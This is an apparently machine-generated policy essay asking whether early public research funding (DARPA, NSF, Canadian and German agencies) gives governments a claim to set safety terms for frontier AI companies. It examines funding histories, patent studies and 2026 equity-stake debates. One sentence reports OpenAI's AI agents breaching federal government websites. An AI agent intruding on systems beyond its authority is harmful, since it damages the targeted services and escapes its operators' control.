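# Does Public Research Funding Entitle Governments to Set Safety Terms for Frontier AI?

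## What the claim says and the steps it depends on

Governments paid for much of the early research behind modern artificial intelligence. In the United States, a large part of the money came through the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds risky long-term projects for the Pentagon, and the National Science Foundation (NSF), which makes grants to university researchers. Canada and several European countries also funded some of it. Private companies now build the most capable systems and collect the revenue. Some economists, commentators and politicians argue that the early public funding gives the public a claim on those companies.

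Public research funding could give the public a claim to a return, meaning that companies owe it money or access because it paid for the research, or a claim to control, meaning that it may decide how people use the resulting technology. AI safety rules are a form of control, so an argument that establishes only a claim to a return does not justify them.

### The claim at its strongest

The economist Mariana Mazzucato bases her argument in *The state is America's biggest venture capitalist. Tesla and Solyndra prove it* (2026) on the history of AI funding. DARPA ran a programme in the 1970s to develop computers that could understand speech, and it paid for early research at the Stanford Research Institute, MIT and Carnegie Mellon University. The agency kept funding language and learning technologies through the 1980s and 1990s, long before much of the work could be sold, and private firms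 came in later. Mazzucato concludes that because taxpayers carried the early risk, it is reasonable and necessary to make AI serve broad social goals, and that governments can do so by writing conditions into funding, procurement and regulation. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) describes a similar pattern of public risk and private reward as well established in biomedical research, where valuable drugs often trace back to public grants.

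The social goals Mazzucato names are healthcare, climate action and democratic participation. Extending the claim to safety takes a further step, and the best argument for it probably starts from the two risks taxpayers bear. They took the financial risk when the research might have come to nothing, and they now live with the risk that the finished technology harms them, for example through a cyberattack or an unforeseen accident. It would be odd if they had no say while investors who arrived after the most uncertain stage decided how much testing is enough.

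Some arguments for a public share of AI rest on something other than research funding. In *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, Senator Bernie Sanders argues for public ownership of half of the largest AI companies by pointing to the books, songs, journalism and computer code used to train their models. If that argument works, the companies owe the people who created that material, whether or not DARPA ever funded anything. Diane Francis defends the same plan by pointing to public research funding. In *Bernie's AI Fix*, Francis (2026) cites a $4.5 million NSF grant to Stanford University in the mid-1990s, which financed the digital library project that grew into Google, and calls it only fair that taxpayers share the profits.

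The argument from research money has four steps:

1. Contribution: public money paid for research that modern AI needed.
2. Entitlement: paying for research gives the public a claim on technology that later draws on it.
3. Scope: that claim covers safety rules, and not only money.
4. Enforcement: a government has some instrument, legal or practical, for acting on the claim.

All four steps have to hold. Someone who gave each an 80 percent chance, and treated them as independent, would give the whole argument about 41 percent (0.8 to the fourth power). The steps are not quite independent, since anyone who believes in an entitlement is more likely to believe in a broad one, so the figure should be higher. Still, the history is the part that the argument's defenders tell best, and the arithmetic is a reason not to judge the argument by that part alone.

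### What a frontier developer makes

A frontier developer is a company, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. It gathers an enormous collection of text, code and images and uses it to train a neural network, a program with a vast number of adjustable values. The training procedure repeatedly adjusts those values until the network predicts the data well. According to *If open source is to win, it must go public* (2025), this takes thousands of specialised chips running for weeks or months. The developer then trains the network further to answer questions or carry out tasks, tests it and sells access.

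The Congressional Research Service's *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* (2026) estimates that large American technology companies such as Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft put roughly $420 billion into AI infrastructure in 2025. No research agency spends close to that much. Anyone who argues that early public funding entitles governments to set safety terms has to explain why that funding should still count for so much when private investment is this large.

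A network's model weights are the values it ends up with after training. Anyone with a copy of them and enough computing power can run the model without the developer's permission, so most frontier developers keep the weights of their best models on their own servers.

A patent is one of two kinds of legal protection that come up throughout the debate. It gives an inventor the right, usually for twenty years from the filing date, to stop others from making, using or selling an invention. In exchange, the inventor has to publish how the invention works.

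Trade-secret law protects valuable information, such as a formula or a manufacturing method, for as long as the owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. The owner can sue someone who steals the information or breaks a promise to keep it confidential, but not a rival who works it out independently.

The Bayh-Dole Act of 1980, the best-known American law on publicly funded research, deals with inventions that recipients make with federal money. A model's weights do not fit easily into that category, because they are a file of learned numbers that developers generally treat as a trade secret. This makes the enforcement step harder.

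### What counts as a safety term

Safety terms are binding requirements on how a developer tests, secures, releases or restricts a model. The most familiar is testing before release, which would require a developer to let evaluators examine a new model before customers get it, for instance to see whether it can break into computer systems. President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 comes close, but it does not set a safety term because companies may decline. It asks them to submit advanced models for a 30-day government review but does not require it (Lichtenberg, 2026, *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie*).

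Incident reporting obliges a developer to tell an agency, within a fixed time, when something has gone dangerously wrong. *Trump says the US might take a stake in OpenAI and Anthropic* (Stan, 2026) describes TIME interviewers asking the president about reports of a recent event of this kind, a breach of federal government websites by OpenAI's AI agents. Rules on protecting weights set security standards meant to stop criminals, foreign intelligence services or disloyal staff from copying the model. Limits on use bar particular purposes or customers, such as anyone seeking help with a biological weapon. These rules intrude on a business to very different degrees. A company can report incidents without changing its product, whereas a testing rule can delay a launch worth billions.

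### Grants, contracts and shares

A government can fund a company or a university in several ways, and what it may demand later depends heavily on which way it chose. American law distinguishes grants from procurement contracts by purpose. An agency makes a grant to support work that serves a public purpose, such as basic research, and receives no product for its own use. It signs a procurement contract to buy goods or services that the government needs.

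Government incentives and purchases can both carry funding conditions, meaning requirements that the recipient accepts in exchange for the money. Mazzucato recounts that when Congress offered chipmakers about $53 billion in incentives in 2022, it prohibited them from spending the funds on stock buybacks, and recipients with projects above $150 million had to share profits beyond a threshold. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) describes new federal standards for AI purchases that require irrevocable rights of use for the government.

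An equity stake is part-ownership. According to Fortune (2026), the government gains if the company pays dividends or if the government sells its shares at a profit. It also gets a vote if the shares carry one. Some supporters of public stakes prefer non-voting shares. An essay in Tech Policy Press argues that any public holding should be structurally passive, because a state with influence over the models could politicise them.

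Whether public money gives the government a stake in a company depends on the terms, as the chipmaker Intel illustrates. According to NOTUS's *Senate Republicans Break With Trump On His AI Equity Idea*, Senator Bernie Moreno, a Republican from Ohio, said that President Biden was going to give Intel $10 billion, while Trump offered the same sum and asked for 10 percent of the company. The Commerce Secretary confirmed an investment of $8.9 billion, according to Euronews (2026). The government funded early AI research mostly through grants and research contracts, many of them with universities, and the terms gave it no shares in companies founded later.

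### How each step can fail on its own

The contribution step fails if Mazzucato's history is wrong. If today's models descend mainly from work that companies paid for, and the speech research of the 1970s contributed little to them, the principle that funders earn a claim would survive but would not apply to these models. A partial failure is more likely. If some of the essential money was Canadian, the argument gives the Canadian government a claim on companies in California that it has no obvious way to press.

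Public funding can plainly matter without entitling the government to set terms. In 2009 the US Department of Energy backed the carmaker Tesla with $465 million and the solar manufacturer Solyndra with $500 million. Solyndra went bankrupt two years later and the government bore the cost. Tesla flourished, but the government got none of the gain because, as Mazzucato describes the original agreement, it would receive three million shares only if Tesla failed. Mazzucato concludes that the state should bargain better, which seems right. But a sceptic can agree and still hold that Tesla owes nothing beyond what it signed. Even if the government should have asked for more, that doesn't establish a debt. The case for entitlement is harder still to make for research grants, since agencies usually want scientists to publish their results so that anyone, including companies, can build on them.

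In an interview for Axios' *Lutnick says U.S. should take a chunk of universities' patent revenue* (2025), Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that if the government funds research and the scientists get a patent, taxpayers should get half the benefit. Someone could agree with that and still think that Washington should not tell the university whom to license. Schneier on Security's *Bernie Sanders' AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good* (2026), a response to the Senate bill, proposes pursuing money and influence separately, with taxes to share the wealth and publicly run AI models to set a standard that private ones would have to match. Under that plan, the public would get both without anyone having to show that funding research gives the government a right to set terms.

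A government can have a good claim to set safety terms but no suitable legal tool to enforce it. The NSF grant that Francis cites went to Stanford before Google existed, so Google cannot have accepted its conditions. Federal agencies keep some rights over inventions they fund, notably the power under the Bayh-Dole Act to require the owner to license an invention to others. But requiring a licence spreads a technology to more users, which is close to the opposite of what most safety terms are for.

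### Authority that does not depend on funding

Even if all four steps failed, a government could still regulate AI developers, because its regulatory authority, the general power to make rules for those under its jurisdiction, does not depend on who funded them. American drug regulators require clinical trials of a new medicine whether the underlying chemistry came from a public grant or a company's own laboratory. Railways became the first industry under federal regulation in 1887, and Euronews attributes this to decades of public fury at the rates they charged farmers and small businesses. The 1887 law covered railways whether or not they had received public land.

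The funding argument adds an answer to developers who say that they built the technology alone and that rules are an intrusion. It probably has a more practical attraction as well. In the TIME interview, Trump repeated his opposition to AI regulation, which he thinks could put companies out of business, but also said that he "might" take stakes in the leading developers. When a president resists new rules but likes deals, people who want safety terms have a reason to seek them through financial arrangements.

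### Moral claim, legal right, bargaining power

The word "entitle" covers three questions that people tend to confuse: whether the claim is morally sound, whether the law recognises it, and whether it gives a government bargaining power. Answering one does little to answer the others. If Mazzucato is right about Tesla, the public deserved a share of the gains but had no legal right to one. A company that sells AI to the government under a contract that includes use rights has to honour those rights even if public research never helped it. Congress can also create new legal rights, within limits. The Congressional Research Service notes that companies or their shareholders may challenge the constitutionality of the Sanders bill if it becomes law.

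Bargaining power can exist without either of the others. Stan reports that OpenAI offered Washington a 5 percent stake in July 2026. No statute required the offer. According to NOTUS, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had first suggested ceding shares to calm public anger about AI, which is a different motive from repaying a debt for DARPA's research. The administration has also bargained with current funding. According to Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026), it has often taken stakes in companies in exchange for federal funds that originally came with no ownership attached.

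This kind of bargaining is why the question is being debated in 2026. Trump and Vice President JD Vance have both spoken in favour of public stakes in AI companies. Chalfant (2026), in *Government stakes in AI*, lists the Democratic senator Brian Schatz as a supporter and found the Republican Josh Hawley "a little bit warmer" to a public wealth fund than to direct ownership. Neither party is united, and NOTUS found at least a dozen Republican offices in Congress opposed to government shareholding. The rules for releasing models are also in dispute, and the two issues have begun to overlap. Tom's Hardware reported that OpenAI floated its 5 percent offer days after Washington had delayed the company's GPT-5.6 model.

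## What public money contributed to modern AI

Public money paid for much of the research that modern AI needed, so the contribution step largely holds. American, Canadian and German agencies funded work that led to today's language models, and in several cases the researchers named the agency in print. Companies paid for the most recent advances. Popular accounts tend to get this outline right but make mistakes in the details, usually by crediting one agency with work that several people did with other funding.

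A developer building a language model, a neural network trained to predict text, needs a network design, a method for adjusting the network's values, a great deal of text, chips fast enough to process it, and some reason to believe that a larger model will repay its cost. Researchers worked these out over about sixty years, and no single programme paid for them all. Even within the United States, federal money for computing research came through several agencies that grew out of successive crises, according to the National Academies' *Funding a Revolution* (1999). The Office of Naval Research and the NSF, for example, were both founded in the years after the Second World War.

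### Who paid for each ingredient

Some funding links are documented in a primary record, such as a paper's acknowledgements or an agency's contract announcement, while others are known only from secondhand statements. Taufer, Mihalcea and colleagues (2025) state in *Now More Than Ever, Foundational AI Research and Infrastructure* that NSF grants supported Andrew Barto, who shared the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, with Richard Sutton for their work on reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards. They give no grant numbers, and their paper, which itself received NSF funding, argues for more federal funding. Their statement is probably true, but it is incomplete because Barto, Sutton and Charles Anderson acknowledged the US Air Force in a well-known 1983 paper.

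*DARPA's Role in Machine Learning* (Alspector and Dietterich, 2020), a history of the agency's programmes, needs similar care, since both authors thank DARPA for its support and a DARPA programme manager helped to organise the project. But it gives dates, targets and team names, so a reader can check most of it.

| Ingredient | Who did the work | Who paid | Country | Evidence for the funding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
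| Perceptron, an early trainable network (1957–58) | Frank Rosenblatt, Cornell | Office of Naval Research | US | Documented in the 1958 paper |
| Statistical speech recognition (1971–76) | James Baker, Raj Reddy and others, Carnegie Mellon | DARPA | US | Documented; programme history in Alspector and Dietterich |
| Backpropagation, Werbos's version (about 1970–74) | Paul Werbos, Harvard | DARPA, for programming it | US | Partly documented; popular claim overstated |
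| Backpropagation, the version that spread (1986) | David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton, Ronald Williams | Office of Naval Research; System Development Foundation (private) | US | Documented in the paper |
| Reinforcement learning (1980s onwards) | Andrew Barto, Richard Sutton, University of Massachusetts | US Air Force; NSF | US | Air Force documented; NSF asserted by Taufer and colleagues |
| Long short-term memory, a recurrent network (1997) | Sepp Hochreiter, Munich; Jürgen Schmidhuber, Lugano | German Research Foundation | Germany, Switzerland | Documented in the paper |
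| General-purpose computing on graphics chips (2004–07) | Ian Buck and others, Stanford, then Nvidia | DARPA and chip companies, then Nvidia | US | Documented for the Stanford work |
| ImageNet, a labelled image collection (2009) | Fei-Fei Li and others, Princeton | NSF, Google, Microsoft and other companies | US | Documented in the paper |
| Attention (2014) | Dzmitry Bahdanau, Kyunghyun Cho, Yoshua Bengio, Montreal | Canadian research council and other Canadian bodies | Canada | Documented in the paper |
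| Chip research for supercomputers (2017) | Nvidia, Intel, AMD and three others | Energy Department, with a company share | US | Documented in the contract announcement |
| Transformer (2017) | Google researchers | Google | US | Authors' employer |
| Scaling laws (2020) | OpenAI researchers | OpenAI | US | Authors' employer |
| Today's training runs | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and others | The companies and their investors | Mostly US | Company spending |

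The transformer, the scaling laws and the training runs are the only rows without a public funder, and they are also the closest to the products companies sell.

The table lists only famous ingredients, which favors whoever funded them, and a longer table would have more privately funded entries. For example, Microsoft researchers published the residual connections that let very deep networks learn, and every large language model uses them. Liu, in *Backstory of backpropagation*, finds a version of the same idea in a book that Rosenblatt published in 1962. The table doesn't always show whether someone who had an idea early also supplied it to the people who later made it work.

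The rows also differ in how much they contributed to current models. ImageNet was important as a test, and language models aren't trained on it. In 2012, a network by Alex Krizhevsky, a graduate student in Toronto, won the annual competition on 1.2 million of its images by a wide margin, which persuaded much of the field to take large neural networks seriously.

### Whether DARPA paid for backpropagation

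Almost every neural network learns by backpropagation. After the network makes a prediction, the method calculates how much a small change in each adjustable value would have reduced the error. It starts at the output and works backwards, using the results for one layer to calculate those for the layer before. One backward pass covers every value. Without backpropagation, a developer would have to change billions of values one at a time and rerun the network after each change, which would make today's models impractical to train.

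The economist Scott Wallsten writes in the Technology Policy Institute's *Want AI Leadership?* that this breakthrough began as DARPA-funded economic research by Paul Werbos at Harvard. If so, it would be the best single piece of evidence for the funding argument.

Werbos gave a different account in an interview for Mind Matters News' *The National Science Foundation and Advancement in Artificial Intelligence* (2022), recalling that the idea came from trying to understand how brains learn. In 1970 or 1971 he showed the exact algorithm to a Harvard professor, who told him it would never work. In 1972 he proposed a thesis on a larger theory of intelligence, and the faculty told him to take a small piece of it that they could understand. He also needed an income as a graduate student, and the Cambridge Project, a joint software venture of Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology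 (MIT), hired him to build the method into an MIT program for econometric models. That job is probably the source of the "economic research" in Wallsten's version.

In *Social Science for Social Control?*, an article in Harvard's student newspaper, Lennihan (1971) reported that the Cambridge Project received about $1.5 million a year from the Defense Department's Advanced Research Projects Agency (now DARPA). The project did not involve neural networks. Its purpose was to give social scientists computers that answered at once, instead of after hours or days. Student radicals denounced it as a tool for counter-insurgency, and the Harvard faculty voted not to join as an institution but let individual professors take part.

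The agency very likely paid Werbos to program a method he had already devised, since it would be odd for a project to hire him to implement something he hadn't yet thought of. But his account is a recollection from fifty years later, and he does not date the job exactly.

A larger problem with the popular claim is that Werbos's version had little influence at the time. According to *Automatic differentiation in machine learning* (2015), control theorists already understood the method in the 1960s. *Deep Learning in Neural Networks* (2014) traces the first explicit and efficient description to a 1970 master's thesis by Seppo Linnainmaa, which did not mention neural networks and, according to Liu, was in Finnish. David Rumelhart reinvented the method in 1982 without knowing of the earlier work, and his 1986 paper with Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams made it popular. The three thanked the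 Office of Naval Research and the private System Development Foundation, so on this evidence the US Navy has a better claim to backpropagation than DARPA does.

Repeated invention also weakens the idea that any one funder was necessary. At least three people in two countries reached the method within about twelve years, on different money, so it would probably have appeared without any one of those sources. This weakens the case for governments as a group less, because public money may well have funded several of the routes. Liu points out that the control theory from which the mathematics could have come was a matter of national security during the Cold War, used in both the space race and the missile race.

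### What DARPA's own programmes produced

Mazzucato's history of AI funding begins with DARPA's speech programme, which Alspector and Dietterich describe. In 1971 the agency set a five-year target and left the method open. A system had to understand connected speech from many speakers, with a vocabulary of 1,000 words and fewer than 10 percent errors of meaning. Two teams at Carnegie Mellon University took up the challenge. One team, James Baker and Raj Reddy, built a system around a hidden Markov model, a statistical description of how a sentence turns into a sequence of sounds. A successor named Harpy beat the target on time, though only for a fixed set of five speakers.

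Given a sound *A*, the method looks for the meaning *M* that makes P(*A* | *M*) × P(*M*) as large as possible. The first factor is the chance of hearing that sound if the speaker meant *M*, and the second is the chance that anyone would have said *M*. Language models still learn from examples, rather than from hand-written grammar, to estimate how likely a piece of language is, but they now use neural networks instead of hidden Markov models.

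However, private firms were working on speech recognition before DARPA, which contradicts the part of Mazzucato's account where they arrive later. *The direction of technical change in AI and the trajectory effects* (Iori, Martinelli and Mina, 2021) dates speech recognition research to the early 1950s at Bell Laboratories, the research arm of the telephone company AT&T. Bell and Japanese companies, especially NEC, led the field for the next twenty years. The two patents that the paper identifies with the breakthrough in statistical speech recognition came from Bell and IBM in the 1980s. DARPA's influence came partly through people such as Baker, who later founded Dragon Systems, which helped bring speech software to market.

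DARPA's support for neural networks was less steady than its admirers suggest. Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert's book *Perceptrons* persuaded many people that simple networks were hopelessly limited, and Alspector and Dietterich report that federal funding for them then dried up for about fifteen years. DARPA returned with a study in 1987, after the 1986 paper made backpropagation famous, and then ran an eight-year programme. The programme paid for special neural-network chips, which ordinary processors soon overtook.

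In 2009 DARPA started a programme in deep learning, which uses neural networks with many layers. Alspector and Dietterich write that this investment led to successes after the ImageNet result of 2012. The dates fit, but the winning network came from Toronto, as did the best many-layered network available when the programme began, which Hinton and two colleagues had published in 2006. DARPA helped a field that was about to take off, but it is hard to show that its funding caused the take-off.

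Its clearest commercial success is Siri, Apple's voice assistant. Some researchers on a DARPA project for an automated office assistant co-founded the start-up that built it. This connection is well documented, but it does little to support a government's claim on the companies that build today's language models, because those models were not developed from Siri.

### From recurrent networks to the transformer

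The strongest case for public money rests on a shorter chain of research leading to the transformer, the network design behind nearly all current language models. Earlier language systems were mostly recurrent networks, which read one word at a time and keep a running summary. The first versions tended to forget words from much further back in the text. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber's long short-term memory, published in 1997 with support from the German Research Foundation, added a protected store that could hold information over long sequences.

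Another weakness of recurrent networks was that they had to compress a whole sentence into one fixed-size summary before they could begin to translate it. In 2014 Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio introduced a method they called attention, which let the network use every word of the original and learn which ones mattered for the next word of the translation. Their paper acknowledges support from Canada's Natural Sciences and Engineering Research Council, the Canada Research Chairs, two public computing networks and the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research, which receives both public and private money. The institute had begun a programme under Hinton in 2004, when neural networks were out of fashion.

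In 2017, Google researchers removed the recurrent part and built a network, the transformer, around attention, so that a chip could process all the words of a passage at the same time. That made it practical to train on far more text. The Google team openly built on the Montreal work, which came only three years earlier, though the transformer could conceivably have been invented without it. Of the public contributions in the table, the Montreal work is the closest to a modern language model, and Canadian taxpayers funded it.

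The scaling laws came from a company, OpenAI, where Jared Kaplan and colleagues measured in 2020 how a model's prediction error falls as the model grows. The error followed a smooth curve, and in their data a model ten times larger had an error about 16 percent lower. This let a company estimate in advance how much a much larger training run would reduce error, which makes it easier to justify spending hundreds of millions of dollars on such a run.

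Public and private money both contributed to the chips used in AI. Ian Buck and colleagues at Stanford developed a way to run general calculations on graphics processors, with money from DARPA and from companies including Nvidia. Buck then moved to Nvidia and led the work on CUDA, the software that most AI researchers came to use. In 2017 the Energy Department awarded six companies, including Nvidia, $258 million for research towards faster supercomputers, on condition that they covered at least 40 percent of the total cost. National laboratories also did early work on the lithography that prints the most advanced chips. But Nvidia's processors already had a mass market in video games, and the company would probably have kept making them faster even without public money.

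In the UChicago Data Science Institute's *Federal budget cuts threaten to decimate America's AI superiority*, the computer scientists Rebecca Willett and Henry Hoffmann write that federal agencies have put over $1 billion into academic research on parallel computing and AI hardware since the 1980s. Their source is a history of one DARPA initiative from 1983 to 1993, so it cannot support a total that runs to the present. They also write that generative AI grew out of NSF-funded university research. That is fair for some strands, but it leaves out work in Montreal and Munich and at Google.

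### Counting the government's part in patents

Histories of this kind depend on which episodes the historian picks, but patents can be counted. Iori and colleagues collected AI patents that the US patent office granted between 1976 and 2019 and kept the 114,670 that were linked to one another by citations. Government bodies owned 929 of them, including 370 held by the Navy and 153 by NASA. Federal money had supported 3,597, judging by the government interest statement that the Bayh-Dole Act requires in such patents. The Defense Department accounted for 46 percent of those. Some patents fall into both groups, so the government owned or funded between 3 and 4 percent of the sample.

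Iori and colleagues estimated a patent's influence by counting the chains of citations that run through it. If three chains of earlier patents lead to a patent and four chains lead from it to the newest patents, it scores 3 × 4 = 12, the number of complete paths through it. This method captures effects that a simple citation count misses, because a patent with few direct citations can score highly if many later patents build on it indirectly.

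On this measure, patents with government backing scored on average 224 percent higher than the rest, after controlling for the patent's place in the sequence, its technical field, the size of the team and the number of legal claims. The advantage was 868 percent for patents that federal agencies owned and 165 percent for patents on inventions that contractors and universities made with federal money.

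Government-backed patents were more influential than private ones early on, but this advantage shrank as the field matured. Iori and colleagues date each patent by the length of the longest citation chain behind it. Their coefficients imply that a government-backed patent at the start of the field had roughly seven times the influence of a private one, and that the advantage disappeared after about thirty links. When they compared each government-backed patent with a similar private one, the advantage started much higher but disappeared after about nineteen links.

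A typical patent's score differs from the statistical model's prediction by a factor of more than a thousand, so we can infer little about any single invention from the threefold average difference. Government-backed patents also received fewer direct citations than others. Iori and colleagues take this as evidence that citation counts miss long-run effects. They may be right, but the threefold difference still depends on the choice of measure.

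Agencies may also have picked areas that were going to flourish anyway. Iori and colleagues tried to rule this out with an instrumental variable, an outside influence on funding that should affect the outcome only through funding. They used the volume of defence-related patenting in the same technical classes a year earlier, reasoning that military research follows geopolitics more than the promise of AI. The estimated effect of government funding stayed positive, which gives some support to its direction. But the estimated size is not believable, because it implies that government funding multiplies a patent's influence by about 10²⁰, which is more than the number of paths in the whole network.

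The share of new US AI patents that had federal support fell from 11 percent in 1989 to less than 3 percent in 2020, according to *Bayh-Dole Patent Trends* (Abdulla and Corrigan 2023), a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). The study covers unclassified US patents granted from 1981 to 2020 and counts only the first in each family of related patents. The 1989 figure may rest on few patents, since AI was barely a category then. In biotechnology, the federal share was still about 18 percent in 2020.

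The share could fall without the government withdrawing, and across all technologies the yearly number of federally supported patents rose from 1,635 to 7,911 over the same four decades. Abdulla and Corrigan suggest that AI needed public money most when it was hard to sell, and that companies could build on existing knowledge once it had a market. This fits the fading influence found in the other study, and it is roughly what Mazzucato would predict. A company could also cite this pattern to argue that the public's part ended long ago.

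Both counts probably miss some public money. Gross and Sampat (2024), in *The Government Patent Register*, digitised 127,852 index cards from a register that President Roosevelt ordered in 1944, and found many government-funded patents whose texts do not mention the funding. Before the 1980s, contractors often kept ownership and printed no notice of it, and many still omit the notice today. Some patents that Iori and colleagues treated as private were therefore publicly funded. If those were as influential as the publicly funded patents they could identify, the true early advantage is larger than their main estimate.

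The bigger limitation is that patents capture few of the ideas behind language models. The densest part of the network that Iori and colleagues mapped is speech recognition, and much of the rest concerns image analysis and control systems. The researchers who developed backpropagation, long short-term memory and attention published their ideas in scientific papers that anyone could use. A study of patents can show that governments backed influential inventions across AI, and did so early, but it can't show much about the particular line of research that led to the companies now under discussion.

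### Government money in research papers

Scientific papers look like a better place to count public support. Foundation models are large models that people can adapt to many tasks, and the best-known are the language models of frontier developers. *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (Hao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) examined 6,517 papers on such models from eight leading conferences between 2022 and 2024. Among the papers with usable funding information, 848, or about 85 percent, had government support. Companies supported 29 percent and foundations 10 percent, and some papers had more than one type of funder.

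The 85 percent figure counts only the papers that named a funding country and agency, which were 15.3 percent of the full set. The 848 papers with government funding are 13 percent of the full set. Nobody knows what share of the papers that named no funder had public money, and those papers probably differ systematically from the rest. Public agencies usually require the researchers they support to acknowledge the grant, while a company's salaried employees have no grant to acknowledge. The figure will therefore overstate the government's share of funding for the research behind modern AI.

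Hao and colleagues also used a language model, GPT-4o mini, to extract details from each paper. They checked it on a sample of 312 papers, but only for chip counts, not for funding. Human readers found chip counts in 172 of them and the model found them in 116. The model may have missed funding statements too.

Even a complete count would cover different work from what frontier developers do. About three-quarters of the papers had a senior author at a university or similar institution. The median paper used four graphics chips, while a leading model needs thousands. Only 13 percent dealt with pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from its main body of text, and nearly half studied how finished models behave when people use them. The most common subject was LLaMA, a family of models that Meta trained and released. So in many of these papers, public money paid academics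 to study models that a company had already built.

The 85 percent figure also combines funding from more than one government. The United States and China led in the number of papers, and a Chinese grant gives the US government no claim on anyone. The study does support the conclusion that public agencies still pay for a good deal of open research on language models, which developers can read and use for free. How much the leading companies use this research is unknown, since they publish little about how they train their best systems.

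### Public and private spending today

Willett and Hoffmann put total federal spending on AI research and development at well under $4 billion a year. The Congressional Research Service puts private investment in AI infrastructure in 2025 at roughly $420 billion, more than a hundred times as much. Wallsten's figure for the same year is lower, at over $300 billion. These estimates vary widely depending on which companies and costs they include.

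Most of the private money goes into data centres and chips, which serve paying customers as well as train new models, while federal research money pays mainly for people and experiments. Comparing public research with private research alone would be fairer, and the gap would be smaller but still very large. Taufer and colleagues cite a reported cost of more than $100 million to develop GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. At that price, the whole federal AI research budget would cover fewer than forty such models a year. DARPA's flagship AI campaign, which Alspector and Dietterich put at $2 billion over five years, would cover at most four a year.

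A count of "AI research" leaves out much of what AI draws on. The federal government spent nearly $200 billion on research and development of all kinds in 2022, according to Gross and Sampat, and some of that went to mathematics, chip physics and the study of the brain. Google DeepMind trained AlphaFold, its system for predicting the shapes of proteins, on the Protein Data Bank, a public archive that researchers had filled over decades, as Willett and Hoffmann point out.

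This kind of accounting needs a limit. Wallsten traces the transformer to nineteenth-century cognitive psychology, and reinforcement learning to B.F. Skinner's experiments with animals. If such remote ancestry counts as a contribution, almost every product has a public funder somewhere behind it, and the argument no longer applies specifically to AI. The attention paper is a much better basis for the argument than Skinner's experiments, because researchers who used it cited it and it lists its funders. How to divide credit among the contributors is a separate problem.

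The present gap between public and private spending does not cancel the earlier public contribution. A modest naval grant could matter a great deal in 1986 because few others were paying, and later private investment doesn't change that. But the gap does matter for future research. Wallsten reports that in 2025 the White House and the House of Representatives sought to cut the NSF's budget by 55 percent while adding money for AI research. Some of AI's ideas have come from fields not usually associated with AI. If governments fund less work in those fields, private funders will have paid for more of the next generation of ideas, and the argument from public funding will be weaker.

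## Whether paying for research creates an entitlement

Public agencies funded several of the ideas behind today's language models, but funding something useful does not always give the funder a right over what others make from it. Those who think it does in this case make different arguments. Mazzucato and Lutnick treat the government as an investor that never received its return. H.L.A. Hart and later philosophers ask whether people who benefit from a joint effort owe it a contribution. Sanders treats human knowledge as a shared inheritance. These arguments differ on what the companies owe and to whom, so an objection to one may not apply to the others.

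### The government as investor

Economists usually explain public research funding as a response to market failure. A company cannot keep most of the benefit of basic research because rivals can use the findings too, so companies do too little of it and the government makes up the difference. On this view, the public gets its return through new products, jobs and taxes. Laplane and Mazzucato, in *Socializing the risks and rewards of public investments*, object that governments do much more than fill a gap, since they also lend to young companies and order products that do not exist yet, often before private investors will take part. Laplane and Mazzucato argue that if profit is the reward for taking risks, a public agency that takes the risk can reasonably share the profit, in addition to any tax.

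Their practical concern is how to pay for failures. A venture capital fund expects most of its companies to fail and covers the losses with a few large successes. A government cannot do this if it bears the losses and gives away the gains. When Tesla repaid its federal loan early, the Energy Department earned $12 million. Laplane and Mazzucato point out that stock options could have been worth almost $1.4 billion, more than two and a half times the $528 million they cite for the failed Solyndra loan. In Daily Maverick's *The surprising new socialist inclinations of big tech* (2026), a columnist applies the same reasoning to AI companies and asks why shareholders should keep the gains when the public provided so much of the initial investment.

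Lutnick also compared the government to an investor in demanding half of university patent income. He told Axios that in business, someone who put up all the money would get half the profits. With such deals in place, he said, "our Social Security system will be paid for". He had already written to Harvard in August 2025 to ask for a list of every patent that came from federal grants, and he planned a similar letter to the University of California. *Commerce Moves to Take Cut of Research Patents* (Zhang, 2025) reports that, as of October, none of the administration's agreements with universities mentioned patents.

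University patent income is far too small to pay for Social Security. American universities earned about $2.7 billion from patents in 2024, according to Stephen Ezell's *Taxing University Royalties Would Deliver Few Benefits, but Great Harms* (2025), published by the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank. Half of that is $1.35 billion, or about a third of one day's Social Security spending. Ezell also cites a study by the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in which only four of 605 income-producing licences brought in more than $1 million. The Bayh-Dole Coalition (2025), a group that defends the Bayh-Dole Act, points out that the law requires universities to share the money with the inventor and spend what remains, after expenses, on research and education.

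Federal agencies paid for $64.7 billion of academic research in the 2024 financial year, according to *Is the government's claim to university patent royalties a better deal* (Chan and Tierney, 2026). The half of university patent royalties that Lutnick wants would return about two cents for each dollar spent. An investor would not accept that return, which suggests the government was paying for something other than a share of the patents.

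The demand would also fall on universities rather than AI companies. The universities probably have little or no patent income to share from openly published ideas such as backpropagation and attention.

Investors also have an agreement with the company they invest in, whereas the research agencies have none because their grants bought no shares. Laplane and Mazzucato conclude that public agencies are "entitled to seek" a share of the rewards, which means they may bargain for a share but have no right to collect one.

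Mingardi (2015), in *A Critique of Mazzucato's Entrepreneurial State*, disputes the history behind the argument. Public spending grew during the twentieth century from about 10 percent of national income to more than 40 percent in most Western democracies, so it would be surprising if none of the money had been connected to a successful invention. Mazzucato traces the iPhone's touchscreen partly to Wayne Westerman, a doctoral student with an NSF scholarship, but Mingardi notes that some 2,000 other students receive one every year. His main objection is that officials did not intend the results Mazzucato credits them with. He and the economist Deirdre McCloskey later wrote a book against her position, *The Myth of the Entrepreneurial State*, which he discusses on Econlib.

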